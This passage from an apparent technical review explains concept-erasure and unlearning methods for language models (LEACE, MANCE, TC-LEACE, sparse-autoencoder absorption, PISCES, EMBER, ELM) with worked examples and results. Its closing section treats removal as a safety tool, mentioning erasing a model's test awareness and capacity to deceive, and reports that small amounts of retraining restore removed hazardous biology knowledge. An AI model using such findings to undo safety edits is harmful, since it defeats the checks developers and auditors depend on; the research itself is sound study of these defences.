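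MANCE trains a nonlinear probe for the concept and, for each activation, finds the direction of movement that changes the probe's prediction fastest. It then finds the activation's nearest neighbours among the unedited activations and the main directions in which they vary. The edit keeps only the part of the movement that lies along those directions, giving more weight to those in which the neighbours vary most. No step may exceed a tenth of the average distance to the neighbours. MANCE repeats this for 60 rounds and retrains the probe every eight, since removing the most obvious signal may expose another.

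The full version, MANCE++, begins with LEACE and then deletes the two directions in which the spread of the two groups differs most. It then starts the rounds of small steps.

Avitan and colleagues tested it on the middle layer of 13 language models with 0.5 to 27 billion parameters. They erased three concepts: sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear), gender in biographies, and whether a response is safe. In each case they tried to protect a second label: the preferred answer for sycophancy, the person's profession for gender, and the response's helpfulness for safety. They set a damage limit, the maximum number of percentage points of accuracy the protected label could lose. For each method, they reported the round with the least leakage within that limit.

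The table gives the average accuracy of a newly trained nonlinear probe. The last column uses a damage limit of five points.

| Concept | Constant guess | LEACE | LEACE and matched spread | MANCE++ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sycophancy | 56.0% | 69.3% | 56.3% | 56.0% |
| Gender | 53.9% | 74.3% | 68.7% | 53.9% |
| Safety | 51.0% | 73.2% | 62.5% | 51.2% |

After LEACE, nearly all the information about sycophancy that the probe could recover came from a difference in spread along two directions. For gender, most of the leakage remained after those directions were removed, so it must have come from other directions, shapes or combinations. MANCE++ brought gender to chance in 12 of 13 models when profession could lose five points, but in only three models when profession could lose one.

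The near-perfect figures in the last column are probably somewhat optimistic. Avitan and colleagues chose the best round using the same test data they report, and their probe was a small network trained briefly. Akbari and colleagues' experience suggests a different type of probe might find more. Avitan and colleagues also measured only what probes could read, not what a language model wrote after the edit.

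A version of the method without the restriction to the natural region left 6 to 10 points of leakage and exceeded the damage limit in many more settings. However, that version also dropped the cap on how far each activation could move, so the experiment doesn't show how much of the restriction's benefit came from the direction of the edits and how much from their size.

### The comparison between MANCE and Obliviator

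Average leakage can be misleading when it includes only the settings where a method stays within the damage limit, because a method that exceeds the limit on the hard settings is scored only on the easy ones. Readers therefore need to consider leakage together with coverage, the number of settings where the method stays within the limit.

The paper's tables are inconsistent about how often Obliviator stayed within the one-point limit. In one table, it did so in 13 of 39 settings and had zero leakage in those. In another, it did so in all 39, reached chance in 13 and had an average leakage of 4.3 points. The detailed results fit the second table, because they include many cases where Obliviator was within the limit but well above chance. By that table's figures, MANCE++ still had less leakage on average, 1.6 points, but it stayed within the limit in only 33 settings.

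The image results show the coverage problem more clearly. Avitan and colleagues erased 40 attributes, such as "eyeglasses" and "smiling", from an image model's vectors for face photographs. For each attribute, they protected either the five other attributes least correlated with it or the five most correlated.

| Protected attributes | Damage limit | Within limit, MANCE++ | Within limit, Obliviator |
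|---|---|---|---|
| Least correlated | 1 point | 39 of 40 | 15 of 40 |
| Least correlated | 3 points | 40 of 40 | 29 of 40 |
| Most correlated | 1 point | 19 of 40 | 2 of 40 |
| Most correlated | 3 points | 34 of 40 | 15 of 40 |

Obliviator's average leakage was zero in all four rows, but in the third row that average covers two attributes.

### Were the more abstract labels harder?

Of the three language concepts, gender was the hardest to remove without damage and sycophancy the easiest. If abstract or relational concepts resisted erasure, we would expect the opposite. Sycophancy depends on how an answer relates to what the user believes, so it can't be identified from a single word, whereas a biography often reveals gender through words like "she".

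Three concepts are too few to establish a trend, though, and each came from a different dataset with a different protected label. The gender task may be hard mainly because gender and profession are correlated, which is the reason Avitan and colleagues give for the dataset's difficulty.

The image attributes show no trend either. After LEACE, a nonlinear probe still beat a constant guess by 40 points for "wearing lipstick", which is visible, and by 15 for "attractive", which is a judgement. The margin for "eyeglasses" was only 3 points, but few people in these photographs wear glasses, so a constant guess is nearly always right and a probe has little room to improve on it.

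How hard an attribute is to remove also depends on which other attributes must be preserved. MANCE++ removed "male" completely within the one-point limit when the protected attributes were the ones least correlated with it. When the most correlated attributes were protected, such as lipstick, heavy makeup and having no beard, the probe stayed 37 points above chance even with a five-point limit, which is no better than LEACE alone. Both tests used the same concept and the same vectors, so the difference can't be due to how abstract "male" is.

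### How much perfect erasure can keep

Perfect erasure means that no probe of any kind can recover any information about the label. As described earlier, the erased activation can keep at most H(X | A) bits of information about the original activation X, where A is the label. *Fundamental Limits of Perfect Concept Erasure* also examines which data allow an eraser to reach that limit.

Erasure is easiest when the groups have matching sets of probabilities. In the earlier example, the four species were equally common, so the eraser could pair each animal with a plant.

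If oaks are three times as common as roses, while dogs and cats are still equally common and half of all examples are animals, the limit is 0.91 bits. An eraser that sends every example of a species to the same point can't reach this limit. Animals split 50–50 between dogs and cats, and plants split 75–25 between oaks and roses, so the eraser can make the two groups look identical only by sending all four species to one point, which keeps no information about species.

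Random choices help preserve information. The paper's method picks a common target distribution and maps each group onto it with as little randomness as possible. With a 50–50 target, it could send dogs to point 1, cats and roses to point 2, and oaks to point 1 two thirds of the time and point 2 otherwise. Both groups are then split evenly between the points, and the result keeps 0.66 bits of information.

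The paper treats the full limit as out of reach for unequal groups, but in this example a third point is enough to reach it:

| Species | Point 1 | Point 2 | Point 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dog | always | never | never |
| Cat | never | half the time | half the time |
| Oak | two thirds of the time | one third of the time | never |
| Rose | never | never | always |

Animals and plants both land on the three points with probabilities ½, ¼ and ¼, so knowing the point doesn't help predict the label. Someone who also knows whether the example is an animal can always work out the species from the point, which is the condition for keeping all 0.91 bits.

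These results assume a finite list of possible activations with known probabilities, where each activation belongs to only one group. That is reasonable for word vectors, since a vocabulary is finite, but much less realistic inside a language model, where almost every new sentence produces a previously unseen vector. For real embeddings, the researchers had to estimate the distributions from samples. Their method then left less information about gender or religion than earlier methods did, but its guarantee depends on how accurate those estimates are.

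The limit also counts bits regardless of whether a model can use them. Pairing dogs with oaks keeps as much information as pairing them with roses, but either choice could make the activation unusable for later layers that depend on it representing a dog.

### When the concept is correlated with a task

Some drawbacks of erasure don't depend on the method. Suppose 100 of 200 chest X-rays show a chest tube, a device that drains air or fluid from around the lung. Of the 100 patients with a tube, 80 have a collapsed lung, compared with 20 of the 100 without a tube. Someone wants to hide the tube but still be able to diagnose a collapsed lung.

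If the erased activations contain no information about the tube, any diagnosis based on them must find the same number of collapsed lungs, r, in both groups of 100. The diagnosis then makes at least |80 − r| mistakes in one group and |r − 20| in the other. That is at least 60 mistakes in 200 diagnoses, so accuracy can't exceed 70%, even if the original activations allowed a perfect diagnosis.

Linear erasure doesn't have to make that tradeoff because it leaves some information about the tube behind. If the first coordinate is +1 for a collapsed lung and −1 otherwise, and the second is +1 for a tube and −1 otherwise, then erasing "has a tube" with LEACE maps (x₁, x₂) to (x₁ − 0.6x₂, 0).

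| Patients | Before | After LEACE | After TC-LEACE |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80 with collapsed lung and tube | (1, 1) | (0.4, 0) | (1, 0.6) |
| 20 with collapsed lung, no tube | (1, −1) | (1.6, 0) | (1, 0.6) |
| 20 with tube, no collapsed lung | (−1, 1) | (−1.6, 0) | (−1, −0.6) |
| 80 with neither | (−1, −1) | (−0.4, 0) | (−1, −0.6) |

After LEACE, the average is zero both for patients with a tube and for those without, as the theorem requires. But among patients with a collapsed lung, those with a tube are at 0.4 and those without are at 1.6, so anyone who knows the diagnosis can use a simple threshold to tell whether a patient has a tube. *Erasing the Wrong Thing* (He, Li and colleagues, 2026) calls this conditional leakage. LEACE also shrinks the gap between the two largest groups of patients from 2 to 0.8 along the first coordinate, which would cause diagnostic errors if the data were noisy.

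### Why erasure on average can fail within each class

He and colleagues prove that this conflict is general. Let Z be the attribute to hide and W a yes-or-no task, with q the share of examples where W = 1. Write c₀ and c₁ for the covariance between the activations and Z within each class of W, ρ₀ and ρ₁ for how common Z is in each class, and μ₀ and μ₁ for the average activations. Then

Cov(X, Z) = (1 − q)c₀ + qc₁ + q(1 − q)(ρ₁ − ρ₀)(μ₁ − μ₀)

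Linear erasure makes the left side zero. If the attribute is more common in one class and the average activations of the classes still differ, the last term is not zero. At least one within-class covariance must then be nonzero to cancel it, so a linear probe can find the attribute in that class.

Stronger erasure can make the edited activations completely independent of an attribute, but they may still reveal something about it to anyone who knows the task label. This must happen if the attribute is correlated with the label and the activations still contain information about the label. It can also happen without a correlation. Suppose the label and the attribute are two independent fair coin tosses, and the activation records only whether they match. The activation by itself reveals nothing about the attribute, but combined with the label it determines the attribute exactly.

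Task-conditional LEACE (TC-LEACE), the repair that He and colleagues propose, aims for zero covariance within each class and accepts a difference in the overall averages. In the example, it maps (x₁, x₂) to (x₁, 0.6x₁). This output depends only on the diagnosis, so an observer can use it to guess the tube with 80% accuracy, the same as with the diagnosis alone.

### Results on X-rays and faces

He and colleagues tested both methods on 19,237 chest X-rays from a hospital in New Zealand. Of the images with a chest tube, 88% showed a collapsed lung, compared with about 11% of the others. The vectors came from RAD-DINO, a model trained on chest X-rays. The researchers trained the erasers and the diagnostic probes on one group of patients, trained the chest-tube probes on a second group, and tested both sets of probes on a third. The scores are AUROC, the probability that a probe ranks a random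 positive example above a random negative one, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

| Measure | Unedited | LEACE | TC-LEACE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tube, among patients with the same diagnosis | 0.870 | 0.771 | 0.767 |
| The same, linear probe only | 0.822 | 0.606 | 0.624 |
| Collapsed lung, linear probe | 0.907 | 0.731 | 0.865 |
| Collapsed lung, neural network | 0.918 | 0.897 | 0.903 |

After LEACE, a probe given the diagnosis as an extra input could predict which patients with the same diagnosis had a tube. LEACE would still have passed the usual checks. A linear probe for the tube scored exactly 0.5 when the researchers trained and tested it on the data used to fit the eraser. On new patients, the best probe without access to the diagnosis scored 0.804, less than the 0.886 from the diagnosis alone.

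TC-LEACE recovered about three quarters of the accuracy that the linear diagnosis lost under LEACE, but it did not make the tube any harder to find. One reason is that its guarantee covers only linear probes. Another is that tubes without a collapsed lung are rare, so the eraser had only about 100 examples for estimating a direction in 768 dimensions. When the researchers fitted the erasers on the same vectors they tested, the linear probe scored 0.564 and 0.530 in the two diagnostic classes after LEACE, and 0.502 and 0.483 after TC-LEACE.

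They also tested 85 pairs of attributes in face photographs, using four image models. After LEACE, the average score within task classes was between 0.86 and 0.90, and 92 to 97% of the original conditional leakage remained, most of it nonlinear. TC-LEACE lowered the score by less than 0.01. It helped the linear task mainly when the two attributes were strongly correlated, and the improvement over all pairs did not pass the statistical test they had set in advance.

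### What conditional leakage means for "dog" and "animal"

He et al. assume that every combination of task and attribute occurs. That is not true of a parent and child concept such as "animal" and "dog", because no plant is a dog, but the covariance formula still holds. If "dog" is the attribute and "animal" is the task, an edit that hides "dog" across the whole dataset and keeps the average for animals different from the average for plants must leave dogs linearly distinguishable from other animals.

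This happens in the earlier four-point example. LEACE on "is a dog" moves the dog to the origin but the cat to (8/3, −2/3, 0), so the two animals are still easy to tell apart. TC-LEACE would instead delete the second coordinate, which, as described earlier, makes dogs and cats identical but leaves "animal" intact.

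## Concepts spread over many features, layers and weights

Most erasure methods described so far start from labelled examples and compute an edit. Another approach is to break an activation into features, find the ones that represent the concept, and switch them off. This can fail because the concept is spread over several features, or because other layers and weight matrices contain more copies of it. General concepts are harder to switch off this way than specific ones, mostly because of limitations in the tool that finds the features.

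### Breaking an activation into features

That tool is usually a sparse autoencoder, the kind of network Diera and Scherp used on hypernymy. It converts an activation h into a long list of feature strengths f, most of them zero, and then rebuilds the activation from the list:

f = ReLU(W_enc h + b_enc)

ĥ = W_dec f + b_dec

ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. Each column of W_dec is the direction that one feature adds to the rebuilt activation. In the standard version, training minimises

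‖h − ĥ‖² + λ(f₁ + f₂ + f₃ + …)

The first term penalises errors in the rebuilt activation. The second, the sparsity penalty, adds to the loss for each active feature. For an activation of about 2,300 numbers, the dictionary may have 16,000 or 65,000 features. The features have no labels in training, so researchers name them by looking at the texts that activate them. To remove a concept, they set its feature to zero before rebuilding the activation.

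One complication is feature splitting, in which a larger or sparser dictionary replaces a general feature with several narrower ones. Removing the concept then requires finding all of them. Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues studied this in *A is for Absorption* (2024) using the first letters of words, because the correct label is always known. In one dictionary for Gemma 2 2B, the concept "starts with L" was split between two features, one for lower-case and one for capital letters. Deleting only the lower-case feature would leave the one for capitals. *Attribution-Guided Distillation of Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) gives the example of a "punctuation marks" feature that splits into separate features for commas, full stops and question marks, with none left for punctuation in general.

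### How "dog" absorbs "animal"

Feature absorption is harder to notice. In layer 3 of the same model, Chanin and colleagues found a feature that seemed to detect words starting with S. It did not activate on "short", even though the model could spell the word and a linear probe classified it correctly. A feature for "short" activated instead. Its direction was only about a fifth as aligned with the probe as the main feature's, but its activation was about five times as strong, so it contributed a similar amount in the "starts with S" direction.

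The "short" feature had absorbed the more general first-letter feature. Switching it off hurt the model's ability to name the first letter far more than switching off any other feature did, but had no significant effect when the researchers first deleted the probe's direction from it.

Chanin and colleagues also proved that the sparsity penalty favours absorption whenever one feature implies another. The proof is easy to follow with "animal" and "dog". Let a and d be perpendicular directions of length 1. Texts about dogs have the activation a + d, and texts about other animals have the activation a. The obvious dictionary has one feature for each direction, and both are active on a text about dogs. Now let the "dog" feature take over a share δ of the "animal" direction, where δ is between 0 and 1:

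- The "animal" feature has strength h · (a − δd) and adds the direction a.
- The "dog" feature has strength h · d and adds the direction d + δa.

On a text about dogs, the "animal" feature has strength 1 − δ and the "dog" feature has strength 1. The rebuilt activation is (1 − δ)a + d + δa = a + d, which is exactly right. On a text about another animal, the strengths are 1 and 0, and the result is again exact. The choice of δ therefore affects only the sparsity penalty. If a share p of all texts is about dogs and a share q is about other animals, the average total strength is

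p(2 − δ) + q

This average is lowest when δ = 1, where the "animal" feature does not activate at all on texts about dogs. If 5% of texts are about dogs and 20% are about other animals, absorption lowers the average from 0.30 to 0.25.

The proof allows the direction d + δa to be longer than 1, but some autoencoders fix the length of every direction. Absorption still lowers the total strength in that case, because the "dog" feature needs a strength of √2, or about 1.41, compared with a total of 2 without absorption.

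Chanin and colleagues saw the same effect in a small artificial test with these frequencies. When the features occurred independently, the autoencoder recovered each one perfectly. When the rarer feature occurred only with the more common one, the rarer feature absorbed the common one. Even when the rarer feature occurred alone in 5% of its appearances, the common feature had a strength of only 0.67 when both were present, compared with 1 by itself. Exceptions such as "hot dog" would therefore weaken absorption without preventing it.

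They found absorption in every language-model autoencoder they tested, including hundreds of published ones, and it was more common in larger and sparser autoencoders. Their measure probably underestimates absorption, because it doesn't count cases where several features share the absorbed direction or where the general feature is only weakened. It also stops working after layer 17 of Gemma, because by then the model has moved information about the first letter to another token. *On the transferability of Sparse Autoencoders for interpreting compressed models* (2025) describes a later measure that avoids this problem by calculating how much each feature contributes to the probe's direction.

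### Why general concepts are harder to switch off

The table shows what remains of the activation in the "animal" and "dog" example after someone switches off one feature.

| Feature switched off | Absorption | Left in texts about dogs | Left in texts about other animals |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Animal" | None | d | Nothing |
| "Animal" | Full | a + d | Nothing |
| "Dog" | None | a | a |
| "Dog" | Full | Nothing | a |

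With full absorption, the "animal" feature is already inactive on texts about dogs, so switching it off has no effect there. The information that dogs are animals remains available to the rest of the model. Switching off the "dog" feature removes too much, because it also deletes that information.

The "dog" feature is active wherever dogs appear, but the "animal" feature can fail to activate for any kind of animal that has its own feature, and a larger dictionary has room for more such features. Generality makes removal harder in this way, but that doesn't show that the model itself stores "animal" in a more scattered form. The direction a is still present in every activation, where a linear probe can read it, and LEACE can remove it when fitted on labelled texts that include dogs.

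Deleting the direction a from the "dog" feature, as Chanin and colleagues did with "short", would also close the gap. But that requires training a probe, which needs the same labelled examples as linear erasure. Their measurements also concern spelling rather than taxonomies. The proof applies to any concept that implies another, but it doesn't show how many kinds of animal a real dictionary would absorb.

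The opposite can happen too. *HiPACE* (2026) uses the word "absorption" for a dictionary that represents "apple", "banana" and "pear" with one shared "fruit" direction and loses the differences between them. Suppose k of these children are active at once, each has a distinctive part of length α, and each active feature costs λ. One shared feature costs λ but misses distinctive parts with a total squared length of kα². Separate features cost kλ and miss nothing. The two options are equal at

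λ = α²k / (k − 1)

Above that penalty value, the shared feature gives a lower loss, and no feature exists for removing "apple" alone. Either the general or the specific concept may lack a usable feature, depending on the penalty and how distinct the child concepts are.

### Building the hierarchy into the dictionary

Several designs are meant to prevent absorption. *C²R* (2026) attributes absorption to the penalty, which treats each text separately and so does not reward features for behaving consistently across texts. It adds a second penalty, for inconsistency, which reduces splitting and absorption without making the rebuilt activations less accurate.

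*Tree SAE* (Cao, Nhat and colleagues, 2026) arranges the features in a tree, where a child feature can be active only if its parent is. The "dog" feature therefore can't be active while the "animal" feature is inactive, which rules out full absorption. A very weakly active parent would still satisfy this rule, so training also requires the top level of the tree to reconstruct the activation as well as it can on its own, then the top two levels together, and so on. This encourages the "animal" feature to activate strongly on dogs.

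On GPT-2 small, mostly with dictionaries of about 24,000 features, the design had much less splitting and absorption than a standard autoencoder. It was only about as good as an earlier design, the Matryoshka autoencoder, which also makes groups of features rebuild the activation in stages but doesn't assign parents. The tree's main advantage was in finding real parent–child pairs.

Such pairs are hard to find because one feature can be active wherever another is without sharing its meaning. One feature for times, such as "today" and "morning", was weakly active whenever a feature for "Republican" and "Democrat" was active. Cao, Nhat and colleagues therefore also require the directions of both features to align with a probe for the child concept. More pairs passed this test in the tree than in the other autoencoders, but some still failed. The tree also left more features permanently inactive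 than other designs did.

They did not use the tree to remove concepts. Anyone who did would have to decide what switching off "animal" should do to "dog". Setting the parent to zero before the rule takes effect would switch off every feature below it, while doing so afterwards would leave the children active. These edits match two of the possible goals for removing "animal", so a tree could at least make the choice explicit.

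No standard dictionary can isolate certain combinations of concepts. Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2026) point out in *A Geometric View for Understanding Concept Learning and Neuron Interpretation* that each feature is active on one side of a flat boundary. The region where several features are all active is therefore convex, meaning that it contains every point between any two of its members. Suppose cats, dogs and horses lie at 1, 2 and 3 on a line. Two features can isolate dogs, but no set of features, however finely split, can isolate "animals other than dogs" by being active together, because any convex region that contains cats and horses also contains dogs.

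### The days of the week need two directions

Some concepts can't be represented by a single direction. Engels, Michaud and colleagues (2024) found in *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear* that language models place the days of the week at the corners of a heptagon and the months at those of a twelve-sided shape. Each of these features is irreducibly two-dimensional because no choice of axes splits it into two independent features.

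The table shows what happens to a perfect heptagon when an edit deletes one of its two coordinates.

| Day | Original position | First coordinate deleted | Second coordinate deleted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monday | (1, 0) | 0 | 1 |
| Tuesday | (0.62, 0.78) | 0.78 | 0.62 |
| Wednesday | (−0.22, 0.97) | 0.97 | −0.22 |
| Thursday | (−0.90, 0.43) | 0.43 | −0.90 |
| Friday | (−0.90, −0.43) | −0.43 | −0.90 |
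| Saturday | (−0.22, −0.97) | −0.97 | −0.22 |
| Sunday | (0.62, −0.78) | −0.78 | 0.62 |

Deleting the first coordinate leaves seven different numbers, so a linear classifier with seven outputs can still name every day. But the days are now out of order, with Monday between Thursday and Friday, which would probably cause errors in a model that computes "two days after Monday" by moving around the circle. Deleting the second coordinate merges Tuesday with Sunday, Wednesday with Saturday, and Thursday with Friday. Days merge only when one of seven particular directions is deleted.

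If the days are equally common, LEACE also erases "is Monday" by deleting only the first coordinate. As in the example of dogs, cats, oaks and roses, a classifier that chooses among all seven days can still identify Monday every time. Erasing the full seven-value label deletes both coordinates and leaves nothing of the circle.

Researchers disagree about whether the circle represents continuous time. In Mistral 7B, Engels and colleagues found that "very late on Monday" shifts the activation towards Tuesday, and "very early" shifts it towards Sunday. *Spokes, not a Ring* (2026) presents evidence that the spaces between the days have no meaning of their own and that the model has seven separate states. In either case, an eraser would have to remove both dimensions.

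### Editing the weights that write a concept

Switching off features in an activation leaves the weights unchanged. Gur-Arieh, Suslik and colleagues (2025), in *Precise In-Parameter Concept Erasure in Large Language Models*, used features to edit the weights themselves. Their method, PISCES, works on the MLPs (multilayer perceptrons), the parts of the layers that process each token separately and that hold much of a model's factual knowledge. The output of an MLP is a weighted sum of fixed vectors:

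MLP(x) = a₁v₁ + a₂v₂ + a₃v₃ + …

The input determines the weights aᵢ, while the vectors vᵢ are parameters of the model. Like single neurons, these vectors often serve several unrelated concepts, so PISCES edits only part of each one:

1. It searches a sparse autoencoder's dictionary for features that raise or lower the probability of words related to the concept. For "culture of Greece", the researchers kept a feature for "Greek", "Greeks" and "Greece", and rejected one that mixed Greece with Italians, Americans and Spaniards.
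2. It runs each vector vᵢ through the autoencoder and selects the vectors in which those features are strong.
3. It sets the features to negative values in the selected vectors, rebuilds the vectors and writes them back into the model.

Gur-Arieh and colleagues removed 11 concepts, including Harry Potter, golf and uranium, from small Gemma and Llama models. They asked the models open questions about each concept and about similar topics. They then trained the edited models on text that was about the concept but did not contain the answers, to see whether the knowledge returned. ELM is Gandikota and colleagues' method, and RMU trains a model to produce random-looking activations on text about the target. The figures are percentages of the unedited model's accuracy.

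| Model and method | Target concept | Similar topics | Target concept after retraining |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B, ELM | 15% | 54% | 85% |
| Gemma 2 2B, RMU | 22% | 77% | 79% |
| Gemma 2 2B, PISCES | 14% | 84% | 52% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, ELM | 21% | 71% | 103% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, RMU | 8% | 87% | 93% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, PISCES | 8% | 88% | 65% |

PISCES was only slightly better at the initial removal, but much less of the knowledge came back after retraining. Even so, the retrained models recovered more than half of their original accuracy. MEMIT, an older fact-editing method, also ended at 52% after retraining in Gemma, but it reduced accuracy on similar topics to 38%. Resistance to retraining can therefore also be a sign of general damage.

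In a later test on eight of the concepts, PISCES reduced Llama's accuracy on open questions from 75% to 5%, but its accuracy on four-option questions fell only from 86% to 52%. The model could still recognise many of the answers it could no longer produce.

### The copy in the token embeddings

That test comes from *Don't Forget Your Embeddings* by Suslik, Shafran and Geva (2026), who suspected that unlearning methods were missing a copy of the knowledge. Each token starts as a vector called its embedding, and the embedding for a piece of "Hogwarts" already carries some information about Harry Potter. If an edit changes only the MLP weights, the embeddings keep this information, and further training can use it to rebuild the rest. Scrubbing every layer's activations while the model runs would cover the embeddings too.

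Their method, EMBER, edits the embeddings and can be combined with other methods. It starts with 300 Wikipedia sentences about the concept and 300 neutral ones, and puts the embeddings of all their tokens into a matrix E. It then approximates the matrix as a product:

Eᵀ ≈ ZY

Each column of Z is a direction, and Y records how much of each direction every token contains. The method lets each direction appear in only 1% of the tokens, so that a direction tends to capture something a few related tokens share. EMBER keeps directions that are at least twice as strong, on average, in tokens found only in the concept's sentences as in tokens found only in the neutral ones. A language model then describes each direction without knowing the target, and decides in a second step whether the description fits the concept. Finally, EMBER subtracts the chosen directions zᵢ from the embedding of each affected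 token t:

eₜ ← eₜ − δ · (sum of Yᵢₜ zᵢ over the chosen directions)

The researchers used sparse matrix factorisation instead of an autoencoder because a vocabulary provides too few and too uniform examples to train one well.

The tests of EMBER covered 18 concepts: ancient Rome, artificial intelligence, baseball, cannabis, COVID-19, the culture of Greece, gambling, golf, guns, Halloween, Harry Potter, heroin, Nazism, pornography, the Republic of Ireland, uranium, Valentine's Day and World War II. EMBER never changed more than 0.14% of the vocabulary. The table shows accuracy on four-option questions, where guessing would score 25%. Before editing, Gemma scored 73% and Llama scored 84%. CRISP trains a model to suppress a concept's autoencoder features.

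| Model and method | After erasure | After retraining | After erasure, with EMBER | After retraining, with EMBER |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B, RMU | 43% | 56% | 30% | 47% |
| Gemma 2 2B, CRISP | 33% | 55% | 29% | 42% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, RMU | 23% | 70% | 22% | 47% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, CRISP | 37% | 76% | 27% | 52% |

In the third row, RMU alone had already reduced Llama to guessing, so EMBER could hardly improve the initial result, but it made a large difference after retraining. A test without retraining would have shown almost none of this benefit.

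Suslik and colleagues report that EMBER cuts regained accuracy for existing methods by up to 33% (from 70% to 47%). Guessing alone would give 25%, so EMBER halved the accuracy above guessing, from 45 points to 22.

They also report a cut of up to 50% for their full method, which combines EMBER with a similar factorisation of the MLPs. After retraining, Llama scored 35% with this method, compared with 70% for RMU alone. The full method differs from RMU in its MLP edit as well as in adding EMBER. In a repeated test on five concepts, Llama's score after retraining was 68% with RMU, 54% with their MLP edit alone and 41% with both parts, so each part contributed about half of the improvement.

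Combining EMBER with RMU or CRISP also reduced the harm to similar topics, but the edited tokens sometimes disrupted other responses. After the full method removed Valentine's Day from Llama, the model could still describe the scent of a rose, but it repeated itself endlessly when asked for a romantic film.

### Did EMBER delete the knowledge or push it away?

One control raises doubts about how EMBER works. Suslik and colleagues replaced the embeddings of the same tokens with the average embedding of the whole vocabulary, which removes everything specific to each token. Llama still answered 70% of the questions about the concept correctly, compared with 46% after EMBER alone. EMBER's larger effect can't come from deleting more token-specific information from those embeddings, since the average contains none.

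A likely reason is that EMBER subtracts too much. At δ = 1 it removes exactly the component it has found, but the researchers tried values up to 200, and erasure kept improving until about 50. At that strength, the edit reverses the component and makes it many times larger. Like strong steering, this can disrupt a model's answers while leaving the concept readable. Random noise scaled to the size of EMBER's edit did much less, leaving Llama at 77%, so the direction of the edit matters. The retraining results still show that the embeddings are an important place to intervene, but they don't show that EMBER has deleted the knowledge there.

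EMBER may also leave other copies of the concept in the model. It changes English tokens, so a question in another language could reach the concept through tokens it didn't change. It also leaves the output vectors unchanged. In Gemma, these are identical to the original embeddings, so anyone with the weights could copy them over the edited embeddings and undo the edit.

### No clear effect of breadth

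Neither study of weight editing tested whether broad concepts are harder to remove than narrow ones. EMBER's accuracy figures are averages over all 18 concepts, and the list contains no clear parent–child pair such as "animal" and "dog". Using the tokens that activate each direction, the MLP factorisation found 46 directions in Gemma for baseball, 31 for golf, 15 for Harry Potter and 15 for World War II. These counts don't follow the breadth of the concepts in any obvious way.

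The PISCES results suggest that how well the dictionary's features match the concept matters more. Across the 11 concepts, target accuracy after erasure was lower when more of the chosen features represented exactly the target concept (correlation −0.72). PISCES worked best for golf, baseball and the Republic of Ireland. It did worse for uranium, because the closest features represented the broader idea of "nuclear". This is the reverse of absorption, since a broad feature stood in for a missing narrow one.

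Suslik and colleagues found the same mismatch when they tried a published autoencoder on Gemma's embeddings. For Harry Potter, it had features for magic and witchcraft in general, while matrix factorisation found a direction shared by names such as Hogwarts and Dumbledore. They found usable autoencoder features for only four of the eight concepts they tried.

Removing a broad concept may also damage a model's general knowledge. In the PISCES experiments, models tended to lose more general knowledge when removing a concept required edits to more features (a correlation of −0.64), probably because every rebuilt vector adds a small error. If removing "animal" required edits to a separate feature for each species, these errors could add up.

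EMBER seems poorly suited to relations. It edits only tokens that occur in the concept's sentences and not in the neutral ones, which works for "Hogwarts". Sentences about who is whose father consist mostly of personal names and common words such as "son" and "of". Editing the names would damage the model's knowledge of those people. The common words would probably appear in the neutral sentences too, so EMBER would leave them unchanged.

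## Concept removal as a tool for AI safety

AI developers would like to remove knowledge that could help someone make a biological weapon, traits such as sycophancy, and perhaps the capacity to deceive. Auditors would also like to switch off a model's awareness of being tested while they examine it. Removal has worked best for hazardous biology, which consists mostly of specific facts. The other targets are more general or relational, and attempts to remove them more often change something else as well.

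### Using the model as its own classifier

Erasure of Language Memory (ELM), the method of Gandikota and colleagues, relies on the fact that a language model can also classify text. Suppose a passage is more likely after the opening "written by an expert in bioweapons" than after "written by a novice". By Bayes' rule, the passage is then evidence of expertise, according to the model's own probabilities. ELM uses this comparison to define what the edited model should predict:

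P_target(x) ∝ P(x) · (P(x | novice) / P(x | expert))^η

The number η sets the strength of the edit. Suppose the model gives a correct technical term a probability of 0.6 and a vague word 0.4. After the expert opening, these probabilities are 0.8 and 0.2, and after the novice opening they are 0.2 and 0.8. With η = 1, the technical term gets a weight of 0.6 × (0.2/0.8) = 0.15, and the vague word gets 0.4 × (0.8/0.2) = 1.6. Once the weights are rescaled to sum to 1, the technical term's probability falls from 60% to about 9%.

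ELM trains the model to match these targets on hazardous text and its original predictions on other text. For smaller models, ELM also trains on fluent continuations generated from the modified probabilities. ELM trains only a low-rank update, in which the change to each weight matrix is the product of two thin matrices. With a rank of 4, changing a 4,096 × 4,096 matrix takes about 33,000 numbers instead of 17 million.

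Gandikota and colleagues set three main criteria. Innocence means the model lacks the target knowledge, specificity means it keeps its other abilities, and seamlessness means it still writes fluently when asked about the erased topic. They also tested resistance to attack prompts. The table shows accuracy on four-option questions, where random guessing would score about 25%.

| Model | Hazardous biology, before | After ELM | General knowledge, before | After ELM |
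|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 71% | 33% | 62% | 57% |
| Llama 3 8B Instruct | 71% | 32% | 64% | 62% |
| Qwen2.5 32B | 83% | 33% | 81% | 79% |

In Zephyr-7B, linear probes for the hazardous knowledge also scored close to chance at every layer. When the researchers changed the training target to random predictions, the model's score on hazardous biology stayed at 58%, compared with 30% for the full method.

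Seamlessness is harder to judge. Gandikota and colleagues measured how predictable the edited model's text was to a different language model. Zephyr's text became less predictable after ELM, though much less so than after RMU, the method that scrambles activations on hazardous text. In Llama 3 8B Instruct, text was less predictable after ELM than after RMU. Predictable text can also be meaningless. When asked about vaccine development, the edited Zephyr replied fluently that "maybe alphaviruses are alpha dominant". The researchers also report some harm to closely related topics, and they tested only English.

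### Why retraining brings the knowledge back

None of the three criteria covers persistence, and ELM does poorly on it. In the PISCES experiments, retraining restored most of the knowledge that ELM had suppressed. *Limits of Convergence-Rate Control for Open-Weight Safety* (2026) similarly reports that none of a range of well-known unlearning methods prevented relearning when the researchers tried enough training settings.

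A model can relearn removed knowledge from very little data. *Model Immunization Beyond Condition Numbers* (2026) tested NPO, a common unlearning method, on hazardous biology in Zephyr-7B. NPO had lowered accuracy to 26%, but retraining on 60 samples raised it to 63%, about the same as the unedited model's score in the ELM experiments. With an added defence called BECON, accuracy after the same retraining was 36%.

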